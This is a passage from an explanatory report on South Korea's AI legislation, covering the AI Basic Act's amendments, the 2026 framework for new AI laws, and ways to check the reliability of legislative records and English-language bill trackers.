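The amendment requires organizations to make training data from government-funded projects available through AI Hub, a website that the ministry has run since 2018. The site serves universities, small companies and others that would struggle to collect the data themselves. At the end of 2025 it offered 945 datasets from government projects, along with data from Korean companies and research institutes, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과* (2026).

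The duty has exceptions for trade secrets, personal data, copyright, national security and other grounds that a presidential decree will set out. The organization running the project judges whether an exception applies. This is practical because the organization knows the data best, but it also gives the first decision to an organization that may prefer not to share. The duty's effect will depend largely on how narrowly the decree defines the exceptions and whether anyone checks these judgements.

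The amendment also lets the science minister and other ministries provide money, technical help and administrative support for data sharing. The science ministry must take steps to maintain the quality of the shared data.

The cabinet approved a related amendment to the law on the data industry at the same meeting. It concerns One-Window, a service that shows users which platform holds the data they need. In August 2026 the service covered 73 public and 15 private platforms. The science minister will be able to ask public bodies and private organizations for information about where their data is, and public bodies must comply unless they have a special reason not to.

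### The drafting group

While members filed separate bills, the ministry was preparing a wider revision. In late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. The divisions discuss the issues separately, and then the whole group tries to reconcile their views. Civil society groups, which criticized the ministry in 2024, now have a formal role in the process, though the ministry still organizes it.

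A smaller group began turning the discussions into draft articles in September, ZDNet Korea reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026). The group includes the division heads and experts who review the text article by article. The organizers wanted study group members to take part because written minutes could not fully convey what the members had meant. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, runs the work.

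The drafters are considering the main issues in the bills already before the Assembly, as well as AI agents and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). An earlier ZDNet Korea headline, from March, listed deployers, deepfakes and safety among the subjects of the review. Deployers are organizations that use another company's AI system, like the hospital in the civil society groups' 2024 opinion.

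An agency official said that, as one option, the drafters might write two or more versions of an article where the divisions disagree sharply. This would make the disagreements easier to see but leave the hardest choices to the ministry or the Assembly. The ministry planned to pursue the revision in the fourth quarter of 2026, after consulting other public bodies.

### The government's principle of November 2026

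On 6 November 2026 the presidential committee, which press reports now call the National AI Strategy Committee, adopted a framework for future AI laws. Its main rule is that ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or changing a decree, before proposing a new act. Demand for AI legislation was growing in fields such as medicine, defence, manufacturing and education, and the committee wanted a consistent approach, according to 박 (2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*.

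The committee counted 477 bills mentioning AI between the opening of the 22nd Assembly and 19 October 2026. The previous Assembly produced 170 in four years, so the monthly rate was about 4.7 times as high. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, told the meeting that ministries should put the AI Basic Act at the centre when they write or amend their own laws, according to the Electronic Times's *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026). Ha wanted to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

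김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports exceptions to the policy of amending existing laws first. The government will consider a separate law first for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. The previous science minister had suggested regulating defence AI separately, and nearly two years later the government still treated this as a gap to fill. The framework also allows separate laws where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

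For companies, the framework favours clarifying existing rules over adding duties, which is close to what industry had wanted from the start. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had spoken for LG at the 2024 hearing, was science minister by then. Ministries may still seek new legislation quickly if AI misuse creates a real risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

The two labelling bills fit this approach well because one narrows a duty and the other clarifies who must carry it out. Kim Hyun's limits on agents and Jeon's protection for workers would add duties, so their supporters would probably have to show that existing rules are not enough. Kim Seong-won had already made a similar argument for the bill on high-risk models.

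The framework is for ministries, and the committee plans to monitor how they apply it. Assembly members can still file bills that depart from it, including ones that would create new AI laws.

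## How far can the record be trusted, and what does it leave out?

The Bill Information System is the best source for the formal history of a bill, including who signed it, which committee handled it and how it ended. It is a much weaker source for how much of a bill became law, and why. A reader can also miss relevant laws by searching for the wrong title.

### Counting the bills that passed

Members filed nineteen AI bills in 2024, and all ended as "discarded as reflected in the alternative". The Assembly passed one committee alternative. The success rate is therefore 0% if only members' bills that passed in their own right count, 5% if the alternative counts as one success, and 100% if every bill reflected in it counts. The counting method also makes a large difference to the rate for a whole Assembly, as in the 18th (2008–2012).

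| Method | AI Basic Act | 18th Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Members' bills that passed in their own name | 0 of 19 (0%) | 5.7% |
| The same, plus committees' own bills | 1 of 20 (5%) | 13.6% |
| Members' bills that passed or merged | 19 of 19 (100%) | about 34.5% |

The figures of 5.7% and 13.6% come from Bae Youngdug, who argues in a study of merged bills that they should count as successes. On that basis, Bae's rate is 40.0%, or 4,890 of 12,220 bills. The 12,220 apparently include committees' own bills, because Bizhankook's *Bills Proposed by 22nd National Assembly Reach All-Time High* counts only 11,191 from members. Including both an alternative and the bills merged into it counts one success several times, so the AI Basic Act would count as twenty successes. Removing the 1,029 committee bills, assuming they all passed, gives the 34.5% in the table.

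Bae, an official in the Assembly's Secretariat, gives two reasons for counting merged bills: the Assembly disposes of them by a decision rather than letting them expire, and the alternative bill achieves their purpose. The second reason is doubtful as a general rule, because Bae supports it with counts of outcomes and a legal argument, which cannot show how much of each bill's wording survived. Kwon Chil-seung's bill has the same outcome label as Jeong Jeom-sig's, although the subcommittee dropped Kwon's ban on certain AI systems and kept most of what Jeong had proposed. To measure how much of a bill survived, a reader has to compare it with the alternative article by article.

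Merging has also become more common. Bae reports that about 15% of bills were merged in the 14th Assembly (1992–1996) and 26.4% in the 18th, so a falling pass rate over those years does not show that members became less successful.

According to Bizhankook, members of the 22nd Assembly filed 7,155 bills in the eight months to 31 January 2025, while committee chairs filed 157 and the government filed 351, for a total of 7,663. Of the members' bills, 771 (10.8%) had passed or been merged. Those 771 include the nineteen AI bills, which produced one law.

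Bizhankook compares the 10.8% with 30.5% for the previous Assembly, but that Assembly had four years to deal with its bills. The article's machine-translated English version describes that Assembly's 7,220 successful members' bills as "enacted", but most must have been merged bills, since only 2,963 bills of any kind passed in those four years.

Bill numbers give a rough total for a later date. A bill filed on 8 January 2026 is numbered 2215928, so the Assembly had received about 15,900 bills in just over nineteen months, or around 825 a month. The numbering probably includes motions and budgets as well as draft laws.

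### How much weight to give a review report

Committee staff's review reports are often the most useful assessments of a bill, but they are not purely technical documents. Bae Yong-geun's *국회 상임위원회 전문위원 검토보고서의 영향요인과 발전방안* analyzes a survey of committee staff. Most respondents agreed that the reports considerably influence how a committee examines a bill. Of the factors that might shape the reports, only political and administrative ones had a statistically significant effect.

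The survey measures perceptions, and committee staff have some reason to think their reports matter. A stronger test would compare the reports' recommendations with the changes committees then made. Still, respondents also criticized the reports, citing too few researchers, too little time, gaps in expertise and the difficulty of staying politically neutral. They also said the government has information that the committees lack. This could be a serious problem for AI bills, because the science ministry both advises the committee and would enforce the law. If staff rely on the ministry to estimate what a duty would cost companies, their report may repeat the ministry's view. Bae Yong-geun recommends simpler procedures for obtaining government data, more staff, more time and a pool of outside experts.

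If a late bill went straight to a subcommittee, the record may contain neither the staff's list of problems with it nor any exchange with the minister about it. This could apply to some of the eight AI bills missing from the civil society groups' October 2024 list. The proposal reason is still available, but it is the proposer's own case for the bill. An examination report covering nineteen bills is unlikely to explain what happened to each clause.

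### Where to look for the bargaining

The subcommittee's minutes are the best place to look for the reasons behind a change. The National Assembly Library's speech database makes them easier to search. According to the Library's July 2025 manual, users can search by speaker, keyword, committee, meeting, agenda item or law name. Subcommittees appear under their parent committees where minutes exist.

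A reader could search for the AI Basic Act by title, limit the results to the 22nd Assembly and then choose the subcommittee that met on 21 November 2024. Downloads normally contain only speeches that include the search term, so they would omit a speech in which a member says "delete this clause" without naming the law. The option to include every speech on the agenda item is therefore better. Users can download 5,000 speeches at a time, or 10,000 if they log in.

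These minutes might show who asked for the investigation power that Park Jun-tae objected to. The text of the committee alternative shows only that the clause was included.

Some bargaining takes place where no minutes are kept, as when the parties' policy chiefs reached an agreement in November 2024. The public learned that the prime minister had settled the copyright dispute when the science minister mentioned it in committee.

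Members' offices may hold papers on such deals, but most of them disappear. Lim and Kim (2024) explain in *A Study on Enhancement Strategies for Parliamentary Activity Records Service* that the Assembly's public systems contain only final records, such as minutes and official committee documents. Each office manages its own drafts and the material it obtains from ministries. The Assembly's archive can ask for these papers but cannot require them, and only 28 of about 300 offices in the 21st Assembly offered to donate any.

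Lim and Kim also interviewed eight people: four archive staff, two people who worked elsewhere in the Assembly and two researchers. One researcher said that members fear opponents will use their records against them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common that fear is, but the fear would help explain the low number of donations. A reader can therefore often see what changed between a bill and its alternative without finding out what each side gave up.

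### AI laws under other titles

A search for the AI Basic Act's title finds bills to amend that Act but misses much of what the Assembly does about AI, including some changes that have become law.

A search for AI in the names of laws would miss the amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that passed in August 2026. Limiting the search to the Science and ICT Committee would not help, because bills on personal information normally go to the National Policy Committee. Yet the amendment may matter more to some developers than anything in the AI Basic Act's 2025 amendment. The data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), describes it in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) as a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest.

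The AI data centre bill, number 2215928, has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Gyeonggi Provincial Council (2026) describes it in a newsletter on legislation that could affect the province. The bill would let a company apply to the science minister for all its permits together, and a permit would count as granted if the responsible agency missed its deadline. Data centres outside the capital region could buy electricity directly from power producers. The bill would also exempt data centres from some requirements for lifts, parking and public art. It went before a subcommittee on 24 February 2026, less than seven weeks after it was filed.

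Bill 2210957, from 20 June 2025, would support the AI industry through AI "mega clusters", special zones for data centres, tax measures, employment subsidies and a separate budget account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Special Law for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2025). It is almost certainly the bill that Shin & Kim (2025) list under Choi Min-hee's name in their weekly digest. The Korean title in the digest has an extra phrase about Korea becoming an AI power, so searching for the English title translated back into Korean might not find the bill.

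A title search can also make a proposal seem abandoned when it has returned in another bill. The merger apparently dropped the user rights in Hwang Hee's 2024 bill, but similar rights returned on 2 September 2026 in an "AI basic society" bill (인공지능 기본사회 및 국민권리 보장에 관한 법률안) from Cha Ji-ho and eleven other members. ZDNet Korea reported that the bill would give everyone a right to basic AI services, to an explanation of an AI system's judgement, and to a review of that judgement. A new body could investigate violations and order corrections.

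Cha's bill proposes a new act that would apply to public services alongside the AI Basic Act, so a list of amendments to the Basic Act would not include it. The bill could help the welfare applicant whom the civil society groups worried about in 2024, because people would not need to be the "user" of a system to have rights under it.

A better approach is to search titles for the Korean word for artificial intelligence (인공지능), and then search proposal reasons for the same word. The abbreviation "AI" is less useful for searching titles because official titles usually spell the term out in Korean. Kyusik Yang's dataset makes it practical to search the proposal reasons of members' bills up to February 2026. For later bills, a reader also needs to check laws on subjects that AI affects, such as personal data, copyright, education and electricity.

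### How English-language trackers compare

English-language trackers can help readers find bills. Digital Policy Alert has a separate page for each bill it follows. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry on the Act in its policy navigator, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Inter-Parliamentary Union summarizes each country's activity in *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025).

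| Source | Coverage of Korea | Bill numbers | How current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Policy Alert | Selected individual bills | On many 2025 pages | Gives filing dates, but often no later stage |
| OECD navigator | The Act as passed | None | Added the Act 18 months after the vote |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union | The Act and selected bills in other fields | None | Updated in May 2026, with events up to March |

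Digital Policy Alert is the most useful of the three for tracing a bill because it gives bill numbers, which lead directly to the official entries. But the titles of its pages on the June 2026 training-data amendment and on children and adolescents have no number. Its pages on the June 2025 bills show only the filing, so a reader cannot tell whether a bill labelled "under deliberation" has stalled or the page is out of date.

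The OECD entry gives the correct dates for the committee and plenary votes but is less reliable on the law itself. It says that the science minister "may" draw up an AI plan every three years, whereas Shin & Kim explain that Article 6 requires one. The OECD added the entry in July 2026 but used the old name, National AI Committee. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the law in force since January uses the new name, Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

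The Inter-Parliamentary Union's list is the broadest. It includes 2026 bills on defence AI, deepfakes and help for small businesses, as well as an amendment that made AI literacy part of national education policy. It also mentions studies by the Assembly's research service. But it leaves out the December 2025 amendment to the AI Basic Act. It also doesn't give titles, sponsors or bill numbers, so the bills it includes are hard to find in the official system.

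Dates can also mislead. The PIPC published its English announcement of the personal data amendment on 27 August 2026, a week after the plenary vote.

Translation can also confuse readers. English sources call the same law a Basic Act or a Framework Act, and translate the rest of its title in several ways. Bae Yong-geun's English abstract uses "examination report" for the staff's review report, although that is usually the English name for the committee's own final report. Bae Youngdug's English abstract gives the share of merged bills as 40.0%. The Korean version, whose figures add up, gives 26.4%, because 40.0% also includes bills that passed.

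### Checking a conflicting bill number

The web address of one Digital Policy Alert page contains bill number 2210903, but the page's title and text give 2210815. Either number could be wrong, or the page could mix up two bills.

The text describes a bill from 13 June 2025 that would amend the AI Basic Act by revising Article 31 and adding Article 31-2. AI businesses would have to make an effort to disclose information about the data used to train generative AI. Copyright holders could ask whether a business had used their work, and a public-private body would discuss these issues.

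The other number has its own page, Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to the Basic Act on the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives a filing date of 17 June. That page cites the Assembly's official notice, which links 2210903 to Kim Ki-hyun, so there are probably two bills.

Shin & Kim's digest for 16–22 June provides a check from outside the tracker. It lists an amendment that Kim Ki-hyun and eleven other members filed on 17 June. The amendment would change Article 31 so that copyright holders could find out whether a developer had trained generative AI on their work. The summary does not mention a general disclosure duty, a public-private body or Article 31-2, so Kim's bill appears narrower than the 13 June bill, though the two overlap.

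The order of the numbers also fits. Bill 2210815 has a date of 13 June, 2210903 of 17 June and 2210957 of 20 June.

Shin & Kim's (2025) digest for 9–15 June lists no amendment to the AI Basic Act, but the firm could easily have left this bill out. The digest lists only 33 bills, and the Assembly was numbering about 120 a week that spring.

Most likely, the web address is wrong and the text is right, perhaps because someone at the tracker confused two similar bills. The number 2210903 is reliable, since the tracker's citation and the law firm give the same proposer and date. The number 2210815 comes from the tracker alone, so a reader should look it up in the Bill Information System before citing it. The official entry would also give the lead proposer and the Korean title, which the tracker's page omits.
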